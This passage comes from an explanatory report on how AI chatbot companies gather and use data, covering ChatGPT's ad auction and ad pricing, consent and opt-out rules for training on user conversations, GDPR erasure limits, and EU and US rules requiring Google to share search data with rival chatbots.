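3. Further checks assess whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the auction considers relevance as well as price, much like the search auctions described earlier. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. They can also report what people do after clicking, such as buying something, and ask the system to look for users likely to do the same. If a user allows personalisation, the system can use their wider ChatGPT activity as well as the current conversation.

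OpenAI keeps much of this information to itself. Its system writes the queries that ads are matched to, and Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers can't see these queries. Advertisers therefore can't easily apply what they have learned about ChatGPT's users to a competing chatbot.

These clicks are evidence about ads, though, and only indirectly about answers. Someone who clicks on an ad for a plumber may have found the chatbot's repair instructions useful or useless. OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and the two systems run separately. The data should improve OpenAI's choice of ads but may not improve the model.

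Advertising could still help indirectly by paying for a better free service. Evans sees this as the main strategic purpose of advertising, because only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying when he wrote. Better free models might persuade people to use ChatGPT more, which would bring in more conversations and advertising. Google benefited in a similar way when it used its search profits to pay for contracts that made it the default search engine.

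The advertising business has grown quickly but is still small relative to ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion within 200 days of its launch, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 a year per user, although many of them saw no ads.

Advertisers are still working out what the ads are worth:

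- **Price per view.** Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks.
- **Price per click.** Advertisers paid anywhere from $3 to $22, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap, according to Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know What 'Good' Looks Like*.
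- **Results.** MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ads attracted clicks at a reasonable rate, but that the problem came after the click.
- **Unsold space.** OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

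The price may have fallen because OpenAI offered more ad space, so the fall doesn't prove that the ads work badly. But a company with unsold space can't yet earn the full value of better predictions, which requires several advertisers competing for the same users. Anthropic has chosen not to collect this kind of data. In July 2026 it repeated its commitment to keep Claude free of ads (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

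### Consent and legal limits

A company may hold conversations that it isn't allowed to train on. These were the main rules in late 2026:

| Type of use | Can the company train on it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and OpenAI's API | Not by default |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts | Yes, if the user's training setting is on |
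| Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude | No |

There are exceptions besides the one for rated conversations. Anthropic may use chats flagged by its safety systems to train the models that enforce its rules. OpenAI may train on sessions in a special programme for sensitive cybersecurity work even if the user has opted out.

Anthropic's new rules on training with consumers' chats took effect on 8 October 2025. Wheeler, who tracks such changes for Open Terms Archive, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic says it lets users choose. If users allow training, the company keeps their data for five years.

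Few people seem to opt out. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly, and only 7% said they had opted out. Losing 7% of its data would increase a company's sampling error by only about 4%. The loss matters more if those users ask different questions from everyone else, such as about their health or confidential work.

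Many participants also wrongly believed that opting out would remove their information from a model already trained on it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning off training stops the company from using stored chats in future training runs, but doesn't affect finished models or training already under way.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK also adopted, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Malki and colleagues explain that retraining a large model from scratch for every erasure request isn't practical, and that methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model don't yet work reliably on models this large. A company may therefore keep some benefit from data that it could no longer collect.

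Tracking mouse or eye movements, as Chang and colleagues did, would raise further problems in Europe. Recordings linked to a user's account are personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for collecting them, such as consent. EU electronic privacy rules may also require consent if a website reads more information from a device than it needs to provide the service. Users must give permission before a browser turns on a webcam, and most would probably refuse if the purpose was to improve a chatbot. A page can record mouse movements without a permission prompt, so users may not know unless the company tells them.

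### AI companies' access to Google's search data

Chatbots that search the web could benefit from Google's data as well as their own. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that the EU's rules explicitly cover these chatbots. According to Rijo, recipients get daily records that include the searcher's region, which could help a chatbot answer questions about local shops and services.

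The position in the US is less certain. Under the court's judgment, Google has to share the data with qualified competitors, who must show they plan to compete with it in search. An AI company with its own search product would have a plausible case, while one that only sells access to a language model probably wouldn't.

Even a company that qualifies in Europe may use the data only to improve its search service. It could learn which pages people found useful for an unusual query, and so choose better sources for its chatbot. The records wouldn't show whether a user liked the chatbot's answer.

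The EU is also trying to reduce Google's advantage in distribution, which Evans expects to matter more than small differences between chatbots. AP reports that Google must let people start rival AI assistants by voice on Android phones and let those assistants carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a restaurant. Rivals could then see whether their own assistants completed the booking, which is usage data Google can't supply.
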